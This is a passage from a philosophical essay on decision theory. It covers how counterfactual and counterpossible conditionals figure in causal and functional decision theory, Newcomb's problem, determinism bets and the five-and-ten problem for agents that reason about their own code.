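With Stalnaker's conditional, exactly one outcome would follow from each action, so the weights add up to 1. (The weights of the material conditionals about the $10 added up to 2.9.) With Lewis's conditional, they can add up to less than 1. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin toss in which you lose $100 on heads and $50 on tails. If "I would lose $100" and "I would lose $50" are both false, both weights are zero, and the bet looks no worse than refusing it. But if you describe the result as one outcome, "I lose at least $50", its weight is 1. Cantwell calls such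 a theory "intolerably sensitive" to how you divide up the outcomes.

Lewis avoided this with conditionals about chances, such as "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be 0.5". This gives the bet its sensible value of −$75. The approach works only if the chance is the same in all the nearest worlds, which Lewis assumed with some reluctance. Stalnaker's version gives the same value if your credence in each of the two conditionals is one half.

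Gibbard and Harper's formula evaluates an action by what would happen if you took it, which can differ from what the action would cause. Kment gives an example in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. You and Mary each have a button. If anyone presses either button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow, and any later press does nothing. You are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you cause the improvement, but the world would improve anyway, so you have no reason to press unless you care about who causes it. The formula correctly gives pressing and not pressing the same value, whereas a rule of causing good outcomes would favor pressing.

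### Newcomb's problem

Because the predictor acted yesterday, we can assume that the nearest worlds where the agent chooses differently have the same amount in the closed box. The agent's credence that it would find the million is therefore the same for both actions. As in Bonanno's model, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever that credence is, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. Bonanno had to assume independence to get this result, whereas here it follows from the assumption about the nearest worlds.

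A one-boxer can accept the formula but reject that assumption. According to Cantwell, some defenders of one-boxing have said that if they were to choose differently, the predictor would have foreseen it. On this view, the closed box is full in the nearest world where the agent takes only that box, so taking one box is worth much more than taking both.

Cantwell thinks this confusion comes from using "were to" conditionals, which can be about pasts that are no longer possible. He suggests using indicative conditionals instead, which on his account cover only futures that are still open. Those futures all share the same past, so "If I take only the closed box" can't be about a world where the predictor did something else yesterday. Read this way, the indicative supports taking both boxes, whereas Lewis observed that one-boxers are the ones who find indicatives convincing. Switching to a different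 kind of conditional therefore doesn't settle the matter unless people already agree about which worlds it covers.

### Which worlds count as near

Stalnaker's definition requires only that the selection function f picks a world where A is true, picks w itself if A is true at w, and meets some consistency conditions. Many functions satisfy these requirements, and some of them would lead an agent to make terrible decisions.

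McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a roof, then steps down without jumping. You say that if he had jumped, he would have died. I reply that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Both remarks seem fine when we make them. You hold the street below fixed, while I add a net to explain why Fred jumps. My conditional backtracks, like Zack's note to Pete.

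The philosopher Andrew Bacon has a case about an electric chair in which pressing button A looks safe on one reading of "if she pressed A" and has even odds of killing the prisoner on another. We can fill in the details by supposing that a fair coin decided whether the button is live, and that the prisoner is cautious and would press it only if she had found out that it was dead. If we backtrack, the nearest world where she presses A is one where she has found this out, so she survives. If we hold the wiring fixed, she has a 50% chance of dying. She hasn't actually found out anything about the button, so relying on the first reading could get her killed.

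Both readings can satisfy Stalnaker's definition. The backtracking conditional isn't vacuous, distinguishes pressing from not pressing, and works when the prisoner is certain that she won't press. So it passes the first three tests from the first section but fails the fourth, because it is bad advice.

Lewis proposed a ranking in 1979 that normally excludes backtracking. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes it. When we look for the nearest world, we should:

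1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep as much of history as possible exactly the same.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

The nearest world where Fred jumps has exactly our history until shortly before he jumps. Then a tiny event, perhaps in his brain, breaks our laws of nature, and he jumps. There is no net, because a net would have needed a different history.

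Later facts are harder to deal with. Kment discusses a lottery example from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. You turn down ticket 17, and then 17 wins a truly random draw. It seems right that if you had bought the ticket, you would have won, so we are holding the result of the draw fixed. Now suppose the company had two identical machines and used the first. "If they had used the second, 17 would still have won" seems false. We hold the result fixed in the first case because buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw, and we let it vary in the second because the choice of machine does.

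Kment concludes that the nearest worlds are those that best match ours in the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect. If that is right, you need to know what an action can affect before you can tell which worlds are near. Lewis couldn't easily accept this, because he wanted to define causation using conditionals. Stern reports that the philosopher James Woodward criticises Lewis's ranking partly for this reason and partly because it is unclear why anyone should judge similarity that way.

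The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel put causation into the conditional. As Schwarz explains on his blog, Sobel's version of "if A, then B" is true when either B is already true and would stay true if A were true, or B is false but A would cause it to be true. This excludes Fred's net, since jumping doesn't put a net there. But the agent then needs causal information before it can evaluate any conditional.

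### Bacon's result about value

Bacon found that the conditional fit for deliberation is fixed by its link to value. A simplified argument shows how this could be so.

Suppose that each action has an actual value, which is how good things would really turn out if the agent took it. This value depends on what the agent cares about. For an agent that cares only about whether C is true, and values it at 1 if true and 0 if false, the actual value of A is 1 if C would be true were the agent to do A, and 0 otherwise. So if you knew the actual value of A for every possible set of preferences, you could work out every true conditional that begins "if the agent did A". If two selection functions picked worlds that differed in some way, they would give A different values for an agent that cared about that difference, so at most one of them can be right about actual value.

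So you can't choose any conditional you like and still say that it measures how good your options are. If the electric-chair button is live, pressing it would kill the prisoner. The backtracking conditional gives pressing the value of surviving, so it isn't the conditional she needs.

This result seems circular if it is offered as a definition. The actual value of pressing the button seems to mean how good things would be if she pressed it, which already uses the conditional, so a person who understood neither term would learn nothing from the definition. The result can still be true and useful, since it implies that a mistake about the conditional will be a mistake about actual value, and vice versa. But a programmer can't use it to choose a conditional. A one-boxer and a two-boxer disagree about what taking only the closed box is actually worth, so each could use the result to support a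 different conditional.

We can check the electric-chair case independently. If you made prisoners press the button at random, about half would die, and this is the number our prisoner needs. You wouldn't get it by watching cautious prisoners who chose for themselves, because they would press the button only after finding out that it was dead, and so would all survive.

### Interventions

An intervention represents this kind of experiment in a causal model. The model represents facts as variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. Stern explains that intervening on a variable removes the arrows leading into it.

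The five-and-ten problem needs only three variables. Let R be the note the agent plans to take, N the note it takes, and M the money it gets:

R → N → M

The equations are N = R and M = N. To find out what would happen if the agent took the $10, you delete N = R, replace it with N = 10 and leave M = N alone. If the agent plans to take the $5, the results are:

| | R (plan) | N (note taken) | M (money) |
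|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set N to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set N to 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

So "if I took the $10, I would get $10" is true, and the agent should change its plan. This holds whether the agent is 5%, 95% or 100% sure that it will take the $5, because the calculation never uses the probability of N and so never produces 0/0. The $100 fine that misled the agent when it used material conditionals gets a weight of zero, because no equation leads to it.

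In the last row, the agent plans to take the $5 but takes the $10. Like Lewis's small violation of the laws, this mismatch changes the action while leaving everything before it the same. Interventions are therefore one way to specify the selection function. The nearest world where the agent takes the $10 is the one you get by setting N to 10.

The fit with Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories isn't perfect. Stern discusses a result by Rachael Briggs that one of Judea Pearl's examples can illustrate. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two riflemen fire because of the signal. Either shot would be enough to kill the prisoner. To evaluate "if the first rifleman fired, then if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would still have died", you set the first rifleman to fire, which cuts the arrow from the signal to him. Then you remove the signal. The second rifleman doesn't fire,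 but the first still does, so the prisoner dies and the conditional is true. The first rifleman did in fact fire, but the conditional's consequent, "if the captain hadn't signalled, the prisoner would still have died", is false, because neither rifleman would have fired without the signal.

An intervention can leave every variable at its actual value and still remove an arrow from the causal graph, so a true conditional with a true antecedent can have a false consequent. This can't happen on Stalnaker's or Lewis's definition, where our own world is the nearest if the antecedent is already true. Stern revises the general theory of conditionals to allow for it. The difference won't affect a simple choice between two banknotes, but it could affect a planner that works out what would happen if it first did one thing and then something else changed.

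Getting the graph is harder. The equation M = N already specifies what each note would pay, including the one the agent leaves behind. It plays the same role as the function R in Bonanno's model, and someone has to supply it. The designer can write it in, or the agent can try to learn it from experiments. Observation alone often isn't enough, because different graphs can predict the same correlations. An agent may also have to act before it knows which graph is right, and Stern develops a decision theory for such agents.

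The rule for interventions doesn't determine which variable to set in Newcomb's problem, so the designer has to decide, just as they had to decide which runs of the agent to replace with a substitute program. Setting only the choice leads the agent to take both boxes, while setting one variable for the program's output wherever it runs leads it to take only the closed box.

### When the past and the laws fix the choice

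The laws of nature are deterministic if the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other time. Suppose they are, and you keep your arm down. In any possible world where you raise it, either the past or the laws must be different. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that this is awkward because you have no control over the past or the laws. You should therefore hold both fixed when you compare your options, but then you can't suppose that you act differently.

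In Lewis's nearest world, a small violation of the laws of nature lets the agent act differently. McNamara describes an alternative from the philosopher Cian Dorr, which keeps the laws but changes microscopic details all the way back through history. For nearly every decision, it doesn't matter which account the agent uses. The $10 note, for example, is worth $10 on both.

It does matter when you bet on the past or the laws. McNamara offers you a bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and costs you $1 if they don't. If you are certain of determinism, you can be certain that you will win $1 if you accept.

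Suppose you are 70% sure that you will decline, and so 70% sure that the past and the actual laws determine that you decline. If they do, then by Lewis's measure of nearness, the nearest world where you accept has the same past and breaks the actual laws slightly. It is still true in that world that the past and the actual laws determine that you decline, so you would lose $1. By Gibbard and Harper's formula, accepting is therefore worth 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × (−$1) = −$0.40, and you should decline. If you had been 70% sure of accepting, it would have been worth +$0.40. Under the formula, then, you should do whatever you already expected to do. The agent with material conditionals took the $5 because of the same fallacy, but here it occurs even though no conditional is vacuously true.

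The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised the best-known cases of this kind. In one, which Kment calls Past-Bet, you choose whether to raise your arm. P is the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws determine that you keep your arm down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If you are certain of determinism, you know that raising your arm loses $1 and keeping it down wins $1. But the formula gives 11p − 1 for raising it and 11p − 10 for keeping it down, where p is your credence in P. Raising your arm therefore looks $9 better whatever the value of p, just as taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better.

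In Ahmed's other case, you bet for or against a theory of physics that you are almost certain is true and deterministic. You should bet on it. But suppose the theory is true and you do bet on it. If you had bet against it instead, a small violation of its laws would have made it false, so you would have won that bet too. The formula therefore rates betting against the theory at least as highly as betting on it, however strong your evidence for the theory is.

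Dorr's version of nearness gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment constructs a new bet where it fails. Here P refers specifically to yesterday's state of the actual world, so moving to a world with a different past no longer changes whether P is true. Under the formula, you should again raise your arm, which loses you $1.

### Replies to the deterministic cases

Some causal decision theorists say that these aren't real decisions. Sobel thought that an agent in such a case can't consistently regard both actions as open. James Joyce takes a narrower view, that you aren't really choosing when the payoffs depend on facts that already settle what you do. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, answer with a case where each possible state of the world rules out only one of three actions:

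| | P (rules out the first action) | Q (rules out the second) | R (rules out the third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second action | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third action | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two actions are open in every state, so this is a real decision. If you are confident that P is true, the standard causal formula recommends the first action because of the 100. But if P is true, you can't get the 100, because P rules out the action that would yield it. The reply is also not much use to a program, which has to output something whether or not philosophers call it a decision.

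Sandgren and Williamson propose a change they call Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first excludes any combination of action and state that it knows would break the laws. For each action, it then rescales its credences in the remaining states and calculates expected utility as before. In the arm case, the only remaining outcomes are losing $1 by raising your arm and winning $1 by keeping it down, so you keep it down. In the three-action case, the first action is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each.

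In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent doesn't know that any combination would break the laws, so it crosses none out and takes both boxes. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem. It is also unclear how sure the agent must be before it crosses out a combination. Sandgren and Williamson remain neutral about an agent that is 99% sure. If the agent must be certain, a small doubt about determinism is enough to make it raise its arm.

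Kment gives a further counterexample to Selective Causal Decision Theory. Someone tossed a coin yesterday, and you are 60% sure it landed tails. Raising your arm wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You know that P is true if and only if you keep your arm down. So raising your arm wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance, and keeping it down wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance. The theory still recommends raising your arm.

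Kment's own rule is to evaluate each action by assuming that the facts it doesn't affect allow you to take it. To evaluate raising your arm, you assume that the past and the laws permit it. P is then false and you lose $1. The rule also gives the right answer in the coin case.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule oddly makes the recommendation depend on whether you think your choice is determined. If you are certain that the past and the laws determine it, assuming that they allow you to take only the closed box is the same as assuming that you will take only that box. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking only the closed box then has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so you should take only the closed box. But if you are certain that nothing determines your choice, Kment's rule agrees with Gibbard and Harper's, and you should take both.

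A program that is certain its code, input and hardware fix its output would take only the closed box. If it then learns that a stray particle has a one in ten thousand chance of flipping its output, it should take both boxes, because nothing fully determines its choice any more. Yet the predictor is as accurate as before. Kment replies that this jump from one box to two isn't surprising, because your credence that the box is full, given that your action is possible, jumps too. That explains the jump, but a designer would still have reason to worry about an agent whose choice depends on such a small risk of hardware failure.

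Kment's rule also has trouble with the third test. Suppose the program is certain that something determines its choice and that it will take both boxes. It then has zero credence that the facts allow it to take only the closed box. To apply the rule, the program must assume something it is certain is false, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

McNamara instead thinks the trouble comes from using one standard of nearness in every context. Which worlds are near depends on the context, as it did with Fred on the roof, and McNamara builds this dependence into causal decision theory. A program would need an explicit rule for telling which context it is in.

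Sandgren and Williamson's first theory also fails in the bet on physics, as they later acknowledged. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame the usual way of evaluating conditionals, not causal decision theory. One of their suggestions is that the nearest world has exactly the same past and laws as ours, even when these rule out the action. On this view, if you had bet against the theory of physics, it would still have been true, and you would have lost. No possible world combines that bet with our past and laws, so the conditional has to be about an impossible world.

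## When the unchosen action is logically impossible

Williamson and Sandgren needed an impossible world for unusual bets on the laws of nature, but reasoning about a program's choice can require one even when the choice is an ordinary one between two banknotes. If the program's code and input fix its output at 5, then "this program outputs 10" contradicts arithmetic and is true in no possible world. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's definitions, every conditional that begins "if the program output 10" is then vacuously true, including both "if the program output 10, it would get $10" and "if the program output 10, it would get nothing".

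For statements about what a fixed program outputs, the possible-worlds conditional always has the same truth value as the material conditional. The two agree when the antecedent is true, and when it is false it is also impossible, so both are vacuously true. An agent that knows this, and is 95% sure it will output 5, has to be at least 95% sure of "if I output 10, I will have to pay the $100 fine". Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the $10 the same total of −80.25 as the material conditional did, and the agent takes the $5.

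A designer could instead use the antecedent "the robot's hand picks up the $10", which is possible even if the program outputs 5, because a loose wire could move the hand. In the nearest world where that happens, the robot gets $10, which is the right answer. But a copy of the program running elsewhere still outputs 5 in that world. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs such a copy, the prediction stays the same whichever boxes the hand takes, so the agent takes both. For the prediction to change with the choice, a one-boxer needs an antecedent about the program's output wherever it runs, and that antecedent is impossible for the unchosen action.

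### What is impossible and what the agent has proved impossible

A possible-worlds conditional about an action is vacuous only when the action is impossible, whether or not anyone has proved that it is. An agent can rule out an action that is still possible, and that doesn't make the conditional vacuous. Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) gives the example "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless, so the conditional is false. Bob's right faucet is similar, because turning it is still possible after he has ruled it out.

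Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly ask what would follow if it were false. The theorem could never have been false, so on the standard definition every answer was vacuously true, though nobody knew it. Not knowing its own output therefore doesn't help a program that uses this definition. The chicken rule stops PA from proving that the agent won't take the $10, but the agent's code still determines its output, so the other output is still impossible.

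You could instead let the agent consider any world that it can't easily refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), by Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, describes a similar account of belief, in which an ordinary thinker may treat a world where Fermat's last theorem is false as possible, but nobody can treat a world where 0 = 1 as possible. The agent could then consider choosing either banknote while it works out what it will do. But once it finds an easy proof of its choice, it can no longer consider choosing the other note, so it needs the same protection from self-knowledge that Bonanno's A1 provides.

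### Is every counterpossible true?

A counterpossible is a conditional whose antecedent could not be true. The best-known example, from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. The conditional is that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children high in the Andes would have cared. This seems false, because the children would never have heard about it, but it is true on the standard definition.

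Lewis and Williamson accept that result. Williamson's simplest argument starts from the principle that if A could not hold without C, then A would not hold without C. An impossible A can't hold at all, so it can't hold without C, whatever C is. Therefore, when A is impossible, "if A were true, C would be" is true for every C. Lewis argued similarly that a conditional with a self-contradictory antecedent is true, because a conditional should be true when its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a contradiction implies everything.

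Williamson also thinks that a theory should treat all conditionals alike, and doubts that "if" would have come to behave quite differently in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible. That is a fair point about English, but these cases aren't rare for a program that reasons about its own output, since they include every action it rejects.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) replies that Williamson's principles should hold only for possible antecedents. It rejects the claim that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Its logic allows the usual reasoning from possible antecedents without letting everything follow from an impossible one.

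Williamson holds that the sentence about the sick children is true and only seems false because of a mental shortcut. We normally treat "if A, C" and "if A, not C" as incompatible, so when we accept that the children would not have cared, we reject the claim that they would. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) describes such shortcuts as reliable in typical cases but prone to fail in fringe ones. Berto and colleagues respond with cases where people don't seem to use this shortcut. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" sounds true, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". If the two sentences instead end with "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both sound false.

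Whichever side of this argument is right, a program needs a way to tell useful counterpossibles from useless ones. Williamson says that truth isn't enough to make a conditional usable. He counts "if Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" as true, but Wiles couldn't have used it to shorten his proof, because he had no grounds for it until he had finished. An agent that accepts Williamson's view would have to check what grounds it has for "if I output 10, I get nothing", and ignore the conditional if the only ground is that it won't output 10.

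### If 5 + 7 were 13

One of Williamson's examples is close to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer 11. Williamson argues that "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right" is true, although it looks false. He reasons that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after another eleven steps 0 would be 1, so if you gave 0 right answers, you gave 1.

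Berto and colleagues reply that the two conclusions depend on different facts. You can conclude that you would have got the sum wrong from just the question, your answer, and the fact that 11 isn't 13. To conclude that you would have got it right, you also need to keep the ordinary rules for subtracting 1 from both sides. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 has already changed how addition works, so they usually have no reason to keep those rules.

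The relevant-logic proof that taking the $10 pays nothing also relies on arithmetic with a false equation, 5 = 10, which is derived partly from the fact that the agent returns 5. Berto and colleagues' approach lets you give up that fact while keeping U's payment rule, so the proof can no longer derive the equation.

But you can't always give up such facts. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one, p, and multiply all the whole numbers up to p. The product plus 1 would have to be prime, because no smaller prime divides it, and also not prime, because it is larger than p. Both conclusions rely on keeping ordinary arithmetic. Berto and colleagues say that the context determines which facts to keep. People usually pick this up from the conversation, but a program needs an explicit rule.

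### Ranking impossible worlds

Nolan, Berto, Jago and others keep the nearest-world definition and add impossible worlds to it. In Berto and colleagues' version, an impossible world is little more than a list of the sentences that are true there, which need not be consistent or complete. In one impossible world the program outputs 10 and gets $10, in another it outputs 10 and gets nothing, and in a third it outputs 10 and the moon is made of cheese. "If it output 10, it would get nothing" can now be false, but whether it is depends entirely on which of these worlds is nearest.

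Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with geometry. If an equilateral triangle had a right angle, its angles would add up to 270 degrees, but it doesn't seem to follow that there would be many even prime numbers. You get both verdicts if a world that violates only the rules of geometry is nearer to ours than one that violates the rules of both geometry and arithmetic. As Armstrong says, this replaces an informal puzzle about counterpossibles with the formal problem of defining distance between worlds.

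The philosophers Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed measuring how far away a world is by counting the sentences in it that conflict with the background facts you are holding fixed. If two worlds have the same count, the one that preserves more of the obvious implications between sentences is closer. Williamson objects that worlds can contain infinitely many sentences, so counting them is unlikely to give a useful measure.

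A program could avoid that objection by using a short list of facts and counting how many each world contradicts. If the list contains only U's two payment rules, the world where the agent outputs 10 and gets $10 contradicts neither, while the world where it outputs 10 and gets nothing contradicts one, so the ranking is right. But suppose the list also includes the true fact that the agent gets $5. The world where it outputs 10 and gets $10 contradicts that fact, and the world where it outputs 10 and gets $5 contradicts a payment rule. The two worlds tie, so the agent can no longer tell how much it would get for outputting 10. The program can easily compute the ranking, but someone must first decide which facts go on the list.

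Berto and colleagues find it natural that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one, but Nolan denies this. The disagreement could matter in Newcomb's problem. If possible worlds are always nearer, then "if the robot's hand takes only the closed box" is about a world with a loose wire or something similar, and the program's output is unchanged. If Nolan is right, the nearest world could be an impossible one where the program itself outputs something else, and the prediction changes with it.

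### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a theory of choice that depends on counterpossibles. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if they performed a certain act, whereas a functional decision theorist treats their decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function had a certain output.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if you see 7336 on one, you can expect 7336 on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of the agent and the predictor, because the predictor is modelling the agent's decision function. If the function's output were different, the act and the prediction would both be different. With a predictor that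 is 99% accurate, the agent should therefore take only the closed box.

The theory doesn't treat every correlation like this. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function, so the chance of cancer is the same whichever output the agent supposes. An agent that enjoys smoking should therefore smoke.

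A mathematical function can't have outputs other than the ones it has, so when an agent compares suppositions about what its own function outputs, all but one are impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding this by having the agent ask "what if I used a different function?" But the predictor models the function the agent actually uses, so this supposition alone would not change the prediction. To change it, the agent would also have to suppose that everyone who predicts the actual function predicts as if it behaved like the different one, which is the same impossible supposition in another form.

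They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They say mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent can do without a complete theory of counterpossibles because it needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output.

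The twin prime example gives Yudkowsky and Soares less support than they need. The conjecture was still open when they wrote, so mathematicians could treat both its truth and its falsity as possible. But they expect an agent that uses their theory to be almost certain that it will take only the closed box, because it can follow the argument for doing so. When that agent considers taking both boxes, it is more like someone asking what would follow if a theorem they had just proved were false.

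In their calculations, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph that shows what depends on the function's output. The agent sets that output as it would set any variable in a causal model. This avoids the contradiction because it cuts the output off from whatever fixed its value, including the arithmetic. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how an agent could work out the graph from observation and experiment, or whether this kind of graph can represent such dependence satisfactorily. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

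### Schwarz's criticism

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

Schwarz's first worry comes from proofs by contradiction. Mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever they can derive B from A, and anything can be derived from an impossible A. Suppose the agent reasons the same way, and its theory cannot possibly recommend two boxes. It can then conclude that if the theory did recommend two boxes, the second box would contain a million dollars, or that it would be empty. Berto and colleagues would say these conditionals are acceptable only in the context of a mathematical proof. That answers Schwarz only if someone can tell the agent which facts to keep in the context of a choice.

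An agent that supposes its function has a different output may also break the laws of probability. It should presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, but basic arithmetic implies that the function doesn't have that output. The agent would then give probability 1 to some premises and less than 1 to something they imply. A graph that omits the arithmetic behind the output avoids this problem, but only by omitting the facts that make the supposition impossible.

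Schwarz also asks whether a function that gave a different output in this problem would still give its actual outputs in other problems. If not, the theory might recommend an act here because a different act would be useful in another problem. In a related example, two people face the same problem. You are sure that having children would make you miserable, but your father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory recommends having children.

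He suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That could be true, because some possible agents choose A, even if they don't use functional decision theory. It would also explain why a predictor who had studied you would have predicted A. Its implications for a copy of you in another room are less clear, because you could have been a different kind of agent while the copy stayed the same.

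### Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length

If nobody can supply the graph, the agent might be able to calculate what depends on what from the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant proposed this at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. He conjectured that C is a genuine consequence of supposing A if the shortest proof of "A ⊃ C" is much shorter than any proof of "A ⊃ not C".

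This often works in the five-and-ten problem, where the genuine proofs need only a few lines of U's code. The conjecture helps less with the program that always outputs Low, because the proof that it doesn't output Med is also very short.

Garrabrant stated the conjecture informally, without defining "genuine consequence", fixing a proof system, or saying how much shorter a proof had to be. Most people at the workshop expected it to be false, but they had such trouble finding a counterexample that they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

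*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with the case described earlier, in which action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent. These are the two programs, which need a halting oracle to run:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 ⊃ U() = 10": return 1
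    otherwise: return 2
```

Action 1 should yield a utility of 10, but Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves "A() = 1 ⊃ U() = 0". If the agent returned 1, its search must have succeeded, which would mean that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and U() would return 0.

PA can't prove the opposite, "A() = 1 ⊃ U() isn't 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would find the proof it searches for, take action 1 and get 0. PA can't rule this out, because it can't prove its own consistency. So PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields anything else, which makes "I would get nothing" a genuine consequence of taking action 1 under the conjecture. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

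Limiting how long the agent can search doesn't rescue the conjecture. With a limit, PA can prove the good conditional as well, by running the agent, showing that the search fails, and concluding that A() isn't 1, which makes the good conditional vacuously true. But that proof has to be longer than the agent's limit, while the length of the bad conditional's proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit, so the bad conditional still has the shorter proof.

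The write-up of the counterexample traces the problem to the first step of that proof, which reasons backwards from the action to the successful search that must have caused it. Zack's note to Pete contained the same kind of backtracking. An intervention in a causal model would cut the link between the search and the action, but a formal proof has no equivalent operation.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding what you want to hold fixed as a premise. It starts from the contradictory premises that PA is consistent and that A() = 1, and gives a high value to statements that have much shorter proofs from those premises than their negations do. From these premises, U's code gives the right answer, U() = 10, almost at once, while a proof that U() isn't 10 has to go through Gödel's theorem. But the post now begins with a note that another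 counterexample defeats this version too. Its author also intended the method only for evaluating an agent from outside, not for the agent's own use.

Using proof lengths as probabilities has a further problem. *Counterfactual Induction* tries to define values for statements in impossible worlds, and shows that these values can't in general form a probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen. The rules allow a value of about one half for each event, for "one of these two", and for "one of these three". The values of the four events then add up to about 2, when their probabilities should add up to 1. If the events were four possible payoffs of an action, an agent that used these values as weights would have much the same trouble as the one whose material conditionals added up to 2.9.

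### Denying that there are facts about unchosen actions

Jessica Taylor, who built the linear-logic model of the five-and-ten problem, thinks agents should reason without counterpossibles. She points out that nobody has a good account of them, and that reasoning about a contradictory world eventually reaches the contradiction. She considers two alternatives.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to compare its actions. Once it knows, those conditionals become vacuous, which doesn't matter because it has finished choosing.

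This is close to Bonanno's view, and it has the same weakness if the agent works out its choice too early. Taylor mainly worries about judging other agents. Suppose an engineer investigates why a robot took the $5. She has run its code and knows it could only have output 5. The conditionals may have been informative to the robot, but they are all vacuous to her, so she can't use them to say that it should have taken the $10.

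### Letting the source code vary

Taylor came to prefer the second approach, which she calls policy-dependent source code. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every series of observations, and source code is one way to write one down. The same code can't produce two policies. So if a robot with code A takes action X, and we ask what would have happened if it had taken Y, we should suppose it had different code, B.

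A robot with code B can take Y without contradiction. The robot that read "your code is A" shouldn't have asked what would happen if code A output Y, because if it had been going to take Y, its code wouldn't have been A. A proof that code A outputs X doesn't stop the robot from considering Y, so Taylor thinks the approach makes the chicken rule unnecessary. The drawback is that what the robot sees when it reads its code depends on what it does later. The supposition also changes the past, because if the robot's code had been B, its programmers must have written B.

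Abram Demski objects that those other worlds may differ from ours in misleading ways. Suppose the agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that would go right after all that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where this problem rarely comes up, and where going right is likely to pay 100. The agent would then go right, although in its own world that pays only 5.

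He also describes how the mistake could keep happening, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The tenth, for example, goes right if it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on no more than a tenth of them. If one in ten of these programs runs in a world with unusually high rewards, then one of the first ten or so probably does. Whenever the real agent has gone left about 90% of the time, it matches that program, and going right looks attractive again. So it may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski says he is guessing at how such an agent would reason, since Taylor hasn't given an exact decision procedure.

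Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because you then have to suppose that a program built only to get the most money goes right when left is obviously better. She finds it more reasonable to suppose that the program isn't built that way. She accepts that worlds with different code could be weird in ways that cause problems, and that her approach will probably have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, because both treat a choice as a sign of what kind of agent you are.

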